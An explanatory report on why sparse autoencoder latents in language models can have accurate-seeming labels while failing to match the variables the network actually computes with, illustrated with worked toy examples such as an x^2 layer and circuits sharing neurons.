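# Sparse dictionary features that look interpretable but do not match a neural network's computation

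## What a sparse dictionary finds and what it is taken to show

Sparse dictionary learning is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. A network that predicts text turns each piece of its input into long lists of numbers, and nobody designs what the individual numbers stand for. A sparse dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. Researchers then describe each item ("Arabic script", "DNA sequence") by looking at the inputs on which it appears, but an item can have a sensible description without matching anything the network uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the method among the mainstream approaches but warn that many of the extracted items may be non-causal or illusory.

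### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the starting one plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and which every layer reads from and writes to. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token separately:

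$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}h + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

The input weights $W_{in}$ turn the incoming vector $h$ into one number per neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output weights $W_{out}$ mix the neurons' values into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices would be equivalent to one, and the layer could only rescale and mix its inputs. Many current models use a gated variant of this design. An activation vector is the list of values at one place in the network, such as the residual stream or the neurons after the ReLU, for one token.

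A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across the values in an activation vector, written as a vector of length one. Its dot product with an activation vector gives the extent of the activation along that direction. Multiplying by a weight matrix also takes dot products, one between each row and the incoming vector. The value along a direction can therefore affect a later layer only if at least one row of that layer's weights has a nonzero dot product with the direction.

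Most neurons in a neural network stand for more than one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer holds more quantities than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a toy network that had to pass five quantities through two dimensions and then recover them. When the quantities were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were usually zero, it kept more of them, in overlapping directions.

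Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two on/off quantities share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ returns $f_1$ and a ReLU applied to $-h$ returns $f_2$, except when both are on and cancel. If each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the share of variance recovered is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear readout recovers 50% whatever the value of $p$. Sparsity therefore lets the two quantities share a number with little error, and dictionary methods try to use the same sparsity to separate them again.

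### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that an activation vector $x$ really is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn the stock from examples of $x$ alone. In the version by Bricken and colleagues, an encoder computes a coefficient $f_i$ for each learned unit, or latent, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those amounts:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

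Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss small on average over the collected activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error term favors accurate reconstruction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says this term keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. The penalty grows in proportion to the total size of the coefficients, which favors describing each vector with few latents, ideally one. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared error. Each $d_i$ has length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

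Neither term in the loss depends on the weights that process $x$ after the layer. If two networks are identical up to some layer but differ in every later weight, an SAE at that layer gets the same training data from both, and from the same random start it learns the same dictionary.

Dictionary training does not use a latent's effects on later computation, and Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because those effects can serve as an independent check. They checked a latent that activates on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When they set the latent's coefficient to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence about that latent, but it comes from a one-layer model, in which latents act almost linearly on the output, and Bricken and colleagues say that they picked their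 detailed examples for ease of analysis.

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary with the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the training target as the only difference between the two.

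### How a latent gets its label

After training, each latent has a direction and a coefficient for each input, but researchers still have to work out what it represents. They usually start with its top-activating examples, the passages of text on which its coefficient is largest. Because there can be thousands or millions of latents, researchers have mostly used language models to interpret them. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

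Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline of this kind for SAE latents. They run 10 million tokens of text through the network and record where each latent is active. A language model then sees 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. A scoring model gets the description and a mix of excerpts, and has to pick out the ones where the latent is active. For one latent that responds to phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. They estimate that writing labels for a million latents would cost $200.

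Paulo and colleagues draw the excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths. Others use only the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, reports giving GPT-4.1 the 40 top-activating examples of each latent.

A latent's label summarizes the inputs that activate it, so it helps predict when the latent will be active but not how it affects later computation. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation for neurons, using the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. The description "full stops" fits both cases, and it would also fit if no later layer used the neuron's output.

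### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers usually want labelled latents to be more than summaries. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 30 million units to trace computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in such models, roughly as cells are the basic units of organisms, though they grant that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks mathematicians whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or finds a new coordinate system in which the activations are easier to describe.

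Papers use "feature" in different senses. Paulo and colleagues use it for any unit in an SAE's hidden layer, while Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the expression of a concept. A paper can start with the SAE meaning and end with the causal one without anyone noticing. Shi and colleagues try to prevent this by grading claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract the feature from the activations, and the highest is that an account in terms of features predicts how the network would respond to changes outside the data used to develop the account. They point out that a good description of a feature in words does not establish that the network uses it.

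In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the two senses of "feature" separate names. Features of the activations help explain the statistical structure of a layer's activations, while features of the model are the quantities the network's own computations use. They claim that any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, is likely to find features of the activations, and that this is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the network.

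They suggest a way to make each notion precise. The features of the activations are those in the decomposition that lets one write down the activations at each layer in the fewest bits. The features of the model are those in the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Every feature is a node in this graph, and an edge joins two nodes when the earlier one helps to compute the later one, so the best decomposition gives a well-structured graph with few edges. One could compute the bit count from recorded activations alone, but finding the graph's edges also requires the network's weights. Both proposals are sketches (the graph criterion, for example, needs a rule for how weak an influence may be before it stops counting as an edge), but they are definite enough to give different results on simple cases.

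Because "feature" can mean either a dictionary unit or a variable in the network, this report uses separate terms. A latent is any unit of the learned dictionary. A model variable is a quantity that the network uses in later computation. An artefact is a latent that reflects by-products of a computation, or biases of the dictionary method, rather than a model variable.

### Coloured shapes

Chughtai and Bushnaq illustrate the disagreement with a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Olah (2023) had already used coloured shapes in *Distributed Representations* to contrast a code that has one unit per combination with one that has separate units for colours and for shapes.

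Suppose the activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, and likewise for the other objects, with all four directions perpendicular and of length one. Suppose also that the later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the latents blue, red, square and circle rebuilds every activation exactly, using two active latents with coefficient 1 each, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with the latents blue square, red square, blue circle and red circle also rebuilds every activation exactly, but uses only one active latent. That latent's direction lies halfway between its colour and its shape, and its coefficient is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The two dictionaries are the same size and equally accurate, but the dictionary of combinations has the lower penalty. Raising $\lambda$ to increase sparsity widens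 the gap.

The encoder can also produce these combined latents easily. The extent along "blue" plus the extent along "square" is 2 for a blue square, 1 for a blue circle or a red square, and 0 for a red circle, so one ReLU with a threshold at 1 is active only for blue squares.

If the next layer has one neuron that responds to blue and another that responds to squares, a causal graph with separate latents needs two edges, one into each neuron. With combined latents it needs four, because the blue neuron needs input from both blue square and blue circle, and the square neuron from both blue square and red square. The separate latents therefore give the simpler graph, although the SAE loss favors the combinations. Chughtai and Bushnaq hold that the combinations also give the shorter description in bits. This is right if each coefficient takes bits to write down, because the combinations use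 one coefficient where the separate latents use two. But identifying which of the four objects is present takes two bits with either set of latents.

Whether the separate latents or the combined one are correct depends on how later layers use the activations. If the next layer had a neuron that responded only to blue squares, a single edge from the combined latent would replace two edges from the separate ones, and the combined latent would be the correct one, even though the activations had not changed. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore reject the obvious fix, a dictionary designed in advance to keep colours apart from shapes, because its designer would already have to know how the later layers use the activations.

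SAEs can learn combinations of features instead of the separate features a network uses, at least in toy models. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a toy network that receives one item from each of two pairs, stores them in two dimensions and then reads all four possible items back out separately. SAEs trained on the stored activations learned combinations of items at almost every setting, across two orders of magnitude in both learning rate and penalty strength. When 75% of the inputs contained only one item, SAEs found the separate items more often, but still not reliably.

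Two pairs are a special case because they yield as many combinations as items. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations from only 20 items, so each combination is rare. The post predicts, but does not test, that SAEs will recover the separate items once the sets are large. If that is right, the problem mostly concerns things that often occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it this way, with "red triangle" displacing "red" and "triangle". A toy model with four items cannot show how common such latents are in a large language model's dictionary.

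Chughtai and Bushnaq add two possible cases in which the data itself has geometric structure. In the first, the inputs lie on a complicated curve, but the network ignores it and treats the two coordinates as unrelated. Someone studying the activations can still find the curve and think it is meaningful. In the second, the activations follow a curve that an SAE splits into 500 small segments, while the later layers use 100 directions, some spaced more closely where the computation needs it.

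In their remaining case, the network itself produces the surplus structure. A layer that approximates a function such as $x^2$ uses several neurons to do so, and the later weights use one particular combination of those neurons' values. The values also vary in other ways, as by-products of the computation, and nothing later in the network uses those variations. The SAE loss still penalizes failure to reconstruct them.

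## How computing one function leaves directions that nothing reads

Chughtai and Bushnaq's post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of an MLP layer that receives a single number $x$ and has to output $x^2$. The layer has ten neurons. Each computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(mx+b)$ with its own $m$ and $b$, so its graph is flat on one side of some point and slopes on the other. Adding the ten functions with the right weights gives a rough parabola. These are the layer's output weights, a vector $w$ of ten numbers, and the layer's output is the dot product of $w$ with the vector of the ten neurons' activations.

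The activation vector has ten dimensions, but the output depends only on its component along $w$. Moving the vector along any of the nine dimensions perpendicular to $w$ does not change the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect an SAE trained on the ten activations to return several directions, but probably not the one for $x^2$. This was a prediction, and they said the experiment looked easy to do.

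### Four neurons, worked by hand

A smaller network shows the same thing with numbers one can check. Take four neurons and one set of output weights:

$$a(x) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)\big) \qquad w = (1, 1, 2, 2)$$

At $x = 2$ the activation vector is $(2, 0, 1, 0)$ and the output is $2 + 2 = 4$. The network outputs exactly $x^2$ at each whole number from $-2$ to $2$, and straight lines connect these points. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* gives the standard bound for this kind of approximation, which for $x^2$ is one quarter of the squared spacing. The spacing here is 1, so the error is at most 1/4. The network reaches this maximum halfway between whole numbers. For example, at $x = 1.5$ it outputs 2.5 instead of 2.25.

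Adding neurons improves accuracy but leaves more directions unread. Ten neurons laid out in the same way, five for each sign of $x$, have a spacing of 0.4 and a largest error of 0.04, but they leave nine directions unread, compared with three for four neurons. Adding depth improves accuracy with fewer neurons. Yarotsky's construction, from *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016), repeatedly applies a tent-shaped function to its own output, and each repetition cuts the error by a factor of four, as *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. This construction also leaves directions unread, because each tent takes three neurons to build and later layers use only one combination of the three.

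The unread directions carry structured information about $x$. In the four-neuron network they are $(1,-1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,-1)$ and $(2,2,-1,-1)$, up to length. The dot product of the activation vector with $(1,-1,0,0)$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations trained to predict some quantity) could therefore recover $x$ perfectly, including its sign, from a direction with no influence on the output. The dot product with $(0,0,1,-1)$ gives how far $x$ lies beyond 1 or $-1$, also with its sign. The dot product with $(2,2,-1,-1)$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, as the output is, but its curve bends the opposite way. These patterns arise because the layer can build a parabola only from hinges.

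### A dictionary that fits the activations

Now consider a dictionary of four latents, named here after the inputs at which they peak:

$$d_{1} = (1,0,0,0) \quad d_{-1} = (0,1,0,0) \quad d_{2} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,0,1,0) \quad d_{-2} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(0,2,0,1)$$

For $x$ between 0 and 1, the activation vector is $x$ times $d_1$, so one latent is enough. Between 1 and 2, the vector is $(x, 0, x-1, 0)$, and two latents rebuild it exactly:

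$$a(x) = (2-x)\,d_1 + \sqrt5\,(x-1)\,d_2$$

Negative inputs work the same way with $d_{-1}$ and $d_{-2}$. An SAE encoder can compute these coefficients without any biases. For example, it can compute the coefficient of $d_1$ by subtracting twice the third neuron's value from the first's and applying a ReLU to the result.

| $x$ | Activation vector | Output | Active latents and coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
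| −2 | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | $d_{-2}$: 2.24 |
| −1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | $d_{-1}$: 1 |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | $d_1$: 1 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | $d_1$: 0.5, $d_2$: 1.12 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | $d_2$: 2.24 |

So the dictionary has zero reconstruction error on $[-2, 2]$ and never needs more than two active latents. Its sparsity penalty is also lower than the plain neurons' when $|x|$ exceeds 1, and equal otherwise. At $x = 2$, for example, the neurons' values add up to 3 and the latents' coefficients to 2.24. No dictionary with directions of length one could do much better, because the coefficients can never add up to less than the length of the vector they rebuild, and the sum for these four latents stays within 3% of that minimum on the whole interval. When the penalty weight is small, the SAE loss therefore strongly favors this dictionary or something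 close to it.

The latents are also easy to label. As $x$ increases from 0, the coefficient of $d_1$ rises to its maximum at $x = 1$ and falls to zero at $x = 2$, where the coefficient of $d_2$ reaches its maximum. The top-activating examples of $d_1$ are all inputs near 1, and those of $d_2$ are all near 2. A researcher who saw only these examples would label the latents "$x$ is about 1" and "$x$ is about 2", and both labels would predict the latents' behaviour well.

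Neuroscientists call such a graph, of a unit's response against some quantity, a tuning curve. SAE latents in real language models have them too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and plotted the latents' coefficients for different calendar years. Each latent covered a limited stretch of years or a repeating pattern. Some followed the decade, and others came on every ten years, with the last digit. But a tuning curve does not prove that a latent is an artefact. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along curves in activation space, for instance from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model does use at least some of the curves that SAEs split among several latents. Tuning curves appear whether later layers read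 the position on the curve or, as in the $x^2$ network, only one function of it.

It is harder to say how finely an SAE with spare latents would divide the $x^2$ activations. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving early. The $x^2$ activations vary in length as well as direction, and a finer division could remove at most the remaining 3% of the penalty, so four latents, or a few more, seem likelier than dozens.

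### The missing readout direction

None of the four latents points along $w$. The cosine between $w$ and the latent's direction is 0.32 for $d_1$ and $d_{-1}$ and 0.57 for $d_2$ and $d_{-2}$ (1 means the directions coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular). Longer training or a better optimiser would not fix this, because the readout direction $w$ reconstructs the activations poorly. A dictionary containing only $w$, scaled to length one, would leave 90% of the activation vector's squared length unexplained at $x = 1$ and 68% at $x = 2$.

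Adding $w$ as a fifth latent would not help either, because its coefficient would be zero in every exact reconstruction. Every entry of $w$ is positive, but any given input switches on at most two of the four neurons. A positive coefficient on $w$ would give positive values to neurons that are off, and the other latents have no negative entries to cancel them. So $w$, the only direction that matters to the output, would be a dead latent in the dictionary.

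The labels describe the sign of $x$ and its rough size, but the output carries no information about the sign. The inputs $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ have no active latents in common, yet everything after this layer receives a 4 in both cases. Someone who took the latents for model variables would conclude that the network distinguishes large positive from large negative numbers at this point. The activations do differ between the two, but the network's later computation doesn't use that difference.

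These latents do affect the output. Setting the coefficient of $d_2$ to zero at $x = 2$ changes the output from 4 to 0. Each latent overlaps with the readout direction enough to affect the output, but it does so by changing a quantity that no single latent represents.

A latent can also have no effect on the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq note that the function need not be continuous, and that a logical operation would also work. One example is "exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is true", with truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)$, compute it with output weights $(1, -2)$. When both statements are true, the activation vector is $(2, 1)$ and the output is $2 - 2 = 0$. A dictionary with one latent along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(2, 1)$ reconstructs every activation with at most one active latent. The second latent is active exactly when both statements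 are true, so labeling it "both true" would be perfectly accurate. But its direction is perpendicular to the output weights, so deleting the latent would not change the output.

### Principal components and gradients

Like SAEs, principal component analysis (PCA) misses the readout direction. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the activations' variance lies along each. In the discussion under Chughtai and Bushnaq's post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of the readers who tried PCA on the $x^2$ example reports two dominant components. The reader explained this result for a network without biases, where every positive input gives a multiple of one fixed activation vector and every negative input gives a multiple of another. The activations therefore lie on two rays, and the two components approximately spanned the same plane as those rays. The reader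 suspected that something similar happens with biases.

The same thing happens in the four-neuron network, which does have biases. If $x$ is spread evenly over $[-2, 2]$, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the variance and the second for 22%. The value along the first rises steadily from negative to positive as $x$ increases, and its direction is exactly perpendicular to $w$, so the direction with the most variance in the layer has no effect on the output. The second component has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, which is more promising, but it is still about 36 degrees from $w$. Only 15% of the variance lies along $w$.

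The same reader found that applying PCA to gradients instead of activations gives the right direction. The gradient here is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each neuron's activation. Since the output is $w \cdot a$, the gradient is $w$ at every input. For any later quantity that depends on the output alone, such as a training loss, the gradient is some multiple of $w$. All the gradients therefore lie on one line, and PCA returns that line as long as one does not subtract the mean first, which would reduce a constant gradient to zero.

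Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had already built a method on this idea. It applies PCA to a layer's activations, discards directions with almost no variance, and then does the equivalent of an uncentred PCA on the gradients of the next layer's features. They tried it on five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Across the five networks, plain PCA kept around 14 directions in the middle layer that looked irrelevant to the later computation, while the gradient method kept 3. In the final layer, plain PCA kept many such directions and the gradient method kept none. So ordinary training does produce directions that vary substantially and go unused. These counts don't show whether those directions are by-products of approximating a function, as in the $x^2$ example. The method brought no substantial improvement on language models,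 so gradients may not work as well there as they do for the parabola.

### How much the example proves

One commenter on the post saw little problem with the $x^2$ case. The commenter argued that an SAE might return five or ten latents for it, but they would still be active on the inputs where the network has to compute $x^2$, and $x^2$ itself could be found further downstream. This is true in the four-neuron network. Because the dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly, the output is a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weight 1 for $d_1$ and $d_{-1}$ and about 1.79 for $d_2$ and $d_{-2}$.

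The reply in the thread was that the same defence works for the raw neurons. They too represent the activations completely, and any variable the network reads from them is a weighted sum of their values. The reply seems right about the network's mechanism, because if a researcher still has to consult the later weights to learn which combination matters, the dictionary has not identified it. The reply does not refute the commenter's other point, that latents may be worth having because people can understand them.

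A second limitation is that the example is about the neurons inside an MLP layer, where Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries. It does not carry over directly to the SAEs that Barez and colleagues describe, which are trained on the output of an MLP block or on the residual stream. In the $x^2$ network, the output weights would pass on only the result, without the unread directions. However, the transformers that add modulo 113 also had unused directions just before their final map to output scores.

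Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge the most obvious objection, which is that anyone can read the important direction directly from the weights, because the $x^2$ layer has a single output and so its output matrix has rank one. The gradient method succeeds for the same reason, since differentiating the output is another way to look up $w$. They accept this, but point out that even the easy solution uses information from outside the activations.

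A researcher can learn much less from the output matrix of a full-sized layer. An MLP layer usually has four neurons per residual stream dimension, so its output weights must map at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space to zero, and a researcher can calculate which. But the remaining quarter may still have thousands of dimensions, and the matrix does not show which directions in it carry the results of which computations. If each small circuit had its own neurons and its own output, the researcher could sort the matrix into blocks and treat each block like the $x^2$ network, but this does not work when many circuits share the same neurons.

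## Why latents cluster when many circuits share the same neurons

A full-sized layer probably computes thousands of functions, and each neuron may take part in many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a small network that computes several absolute values on shared neurons, and suggests that real networks noisily simulate larger, much sparser ones.

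If many circuits share the same neurons, the unread directions of one computation overlap with those of many others. Chughtai and Bushnaq, in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, still expect latents to cluster around individual computations, which would make the latents look meaningful. They expect this because of how a network can share neurons without mixing up its results.

### Fitting many small networks into one

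Take $T$ small networks that do unrelated jobs. Each has $n$ parameters, $m$ neurons per layer and a residual stream of $d$ dimensions. The aim is to build one large network that can do all $T$ jobs, with $M$ neurons per layer and a residual stream of $D$ dimensions. If every small network had its own neurons, the large one would have room for only $M/m$ of them. A construction from 2024 fits in many more, provided that the small networks tolerate a little noise and that any one input needs at most $k$ of them, with $k$ far below $T$. It works like this:

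1. Each small network gets a random $d$-dimensional subspace of the large residual stream. The subspaces can't all be perpendicular, but two random directions in $D$ dimensions have a mean squared cosine of only $1/D$.
2. To run one layer of a small network, the large network projects its residual stream onto that subspace and applies the small network's input weights. It sends the value meant for each small neuron to several large neurons, about $\log M$ of them, chosen at random. Every large neuron adds up what it receives from all the small networks it serves, and then applies its ReLU.
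3. On the way out, the large network averages over the copies of each small neuron, applies the small network's output weights, and writes the result back into the same subspace.

Two kinds of interference limit how many small networks fit. Read-in interference occurs because the small networks' subspaces in the residual stream overlap slightly, so the input weights of one network also pick up some activity from the others. A wider residual stream reduces this. Read-out interference occurs when two active small networks share a neuron. The neuron receives the sum of their inputs, so its value can be wrong for both.

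The copies protect against read-out interference. Suppose there are 40,000 neurons and 20 active small networks with ten neurons each. Without copies, an active small network has about a 5% chance of sharing a neuron with another active one, and nothing corrects the wrong value that results. With eleven copies of each neuron (the natural logarithm of 40,000 is 10.6), active networks routinely share neurons, and about 5% of the copies are wrong at any time. But the chance that more than half of a given neuron's copies are wrong at once is less than 1 in 100,000, so their average is usually close to the right value.

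Read-in interference turns out to be the tighter limit. To keep it at a level that the small networks tolerate, the large network needs

$$N = \tilde{O}(k\,T\,n)$$

parameters, where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The number of jobs therefore grows with the number of parameters, roughly as $MD/(kmd)$, and not with the number of neurons. No construction could do much better than linear growth, because it takes some number of bits to specify each job and the parameters have to hold all of them.

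### What the 2025 correction changed

The 2024 calculation was wrong about depth. Noise grows too much from layer to layer, so a network built this way would fail after a few layers. A 2025 sequel changed the construction. It drops the residual stream and places circuits (its name for the small networks) directly on the network's neurons. Each circuit neuron is copied onto several network neurons, and any two neurons from different circuits overlap on at most one of them. Circuits must also stay at zero when they receive only a little noise, so the flat half of the ReLU deletes the noise in circuits that are not in use. The largest remaining error appears only in the second layer, after activity has leaked from active circuits into inactive ones and come back as noise.

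If every circuit has to work on every input, the corrected limit is about

$$T_{\max} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{M^2}{k^2 m^2}\right)$$

circuits. A layer that connects $M$ neurons to $M$ neurons has $M^2$ weights, so capacity still grows in proportion to the parameters, and the main conclusion of 2024 survives. But doubling the number of active circuits now cuts the capacity to a quarter. Storage is much cheaper than computation: the number of quantities that a layer can hold, if it never has to compute with them, grows exponentially with its width.

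*Rotations in superposition* tests the corrected construction with hand-set weights. The network has 1,000 neurons per layer and contains 557 circuits of four neurons each, which would need 2,228 neurons without sharing. In every layer, each circuit whose on/off signal is on rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own angle. The average circuit did better than a trivial guess for three rotations in a row, or four when only one circuit was active. With three active, at least one of the 557 circuits failed on its first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to switch on the neurons of inactive circuits, it grew faster with every layer, which the post compares to a seizure. In the comments, one of the experimenters says the theory works when $Tm^2/M^2$ is below 0.004, and the value for this network is 0.009.

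### 80,000 functions on 40,000 neurons

The example in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* is a single MLP layer with 40,000 neurons, which computes 80,000 functions and writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function takes one number as input and needs ten neurons, and most of the inputs are zero most of the time. If every function uses ten random neurons, the sharing works out as follows:

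| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Functions per neuron | 80,000 × 10 / 40,000 | 20 |
| Neurons that two random circuits have in common | 10 × 10 / 40,000 | 0.0025 |
| Circuits that overlap with a given circuit | 80,000 × 0.0025 | 200 |
| Neurons that an active circuit shares with 19 other active ones | 19 × 0.0025 | 0.05 |

A circuit shares neurons with 200 others, but when 20 circuits are active, no other active circuit uses any of its ten neurons about 95% of the time.

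These numbers are near the limit of what the corrected construction allows. $Tm^2/M^2$ is 0.005, a little above the range where the theory worked in the rotation test. The formula for $T_{\max}$ gives 40,000 with 20 active circuits, half of what the example needs, and 160,000 with ten. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so neither is a sharp limit. A single layer also avoids the worst noise, which develops only when there is a second layer. Still, a deep network could probably contain layers like this one only if very few circuits were active at a time.

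Each circuit occupies a ten-dimensional "circuit subspace" of the 40,000-dimensional activation space, and later layers may need only one direction in it, the readout direction. In the $x^2$ layer, the output weights were that direction. Here, each of the 10,000 rows of the output matrix is a weighted sum of all 80,000 readout directions, and the weights depend on the direction in which each result enters the residual stream. We could approximate the readout directions if we knew those 80,000 residual-stream directions, but finding the residual-stream directions is as hard as the original problem.

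### From shared neurons to clustered latents

Suppose that 20 circuits are active and that none of them share a neuron on this input. The activation vector is then a sum of 20 separate pieces,

$$a = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{20},$$

where each piece is nonzero only on its own circuit's ten neurons. To reconstruct $a$, an SAE has to reconstruct every piece. A latent that points partly outside a circuit's ten neurons puts values on neurons that should be at zero, and this adds to the squared error. Latents inside the circuit subspaces avoid that error.

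A dictionary with one latent per neuron would also reconstruct everything, but with a higher penalty, as in the four-neuron $x^2$ network. The loss therefore favors latents that belong to a circuit, as long as the dictionary is large enough to include them. If each circuit needed four latents, as in that network, the layer would need 320,000 latents. A smaller dictionary would have to give each circuit fewer latents or leave out rarely active circuits.

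A latent of this kind is active when its circuit is active and seldom otherwise, because another circuit could activate it only by producing a similar pattern on the same neurons. Its top-activating examples are therefore inputs that the circuit responds to, and they share a subject. For example, a circuit might receive the temperature mentioned in a passage and output how far it is from comfortable. Like $x^2$, this function has the same value on both sides of a midpoint, so frost and heat can produce the same output. The circuit's latents might be labeled "freezing weather" and "hot weather". Both labels would predict the latents' activations well and correctly identify temperature as the subject. But later layers receive only the degree of discomfort, which neither label mentions.

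Being in the right subspace doesn't bring a latent very close to the readout direction. In a ten-dimensional subspace, a direction's squared cosines with ten perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 0.1 with the readout direction. Only about one in 6,000 random directions in the subspace has a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value. For a random direction in the whole layer, the average squared cosine is 1/40,000. On average, a random latent in the circuit subspace therefore has 4,000 times as much of its squared length along the readout direction as a random latent in the layer, but nine tenths of its squared length lies along directions that nothing reads. SAE latents are not random, so the 0.1 is only a baseline. For example, in a ten-neuron circuit for $x^2$, the latent for $x = 2$ has a squared cosine of 0.33 with the readout direction.

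Sorting the dictionary by similarity would also reveal groups of latents with related subjects, as one would hope to see in a good dictionary. Two random directions in the same circuit subspace have a mean squared cosine of 0.1. Two latents from different circuits nearly always have a cosine of exactly zero, because 99.75% of circuit pairs share no neurons.

Real dictionaries do have groups of related latents, but similarity of meaning could also explain them. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* illustrates this with an imagined space in which sentences with similar meanings are close together. A sentence about blue boats is near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. These clusters exist because the world contains many similar things to write about, and a method that behaves like clustering will find them whether or not any circuit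 is involved. If the circuit explanation is right, the latents in a group should also put most of their weight on the same few neurons, and later weights should read only a few directions among those neurons. Similarity of meaning alone gives no reason to expect either pattern.

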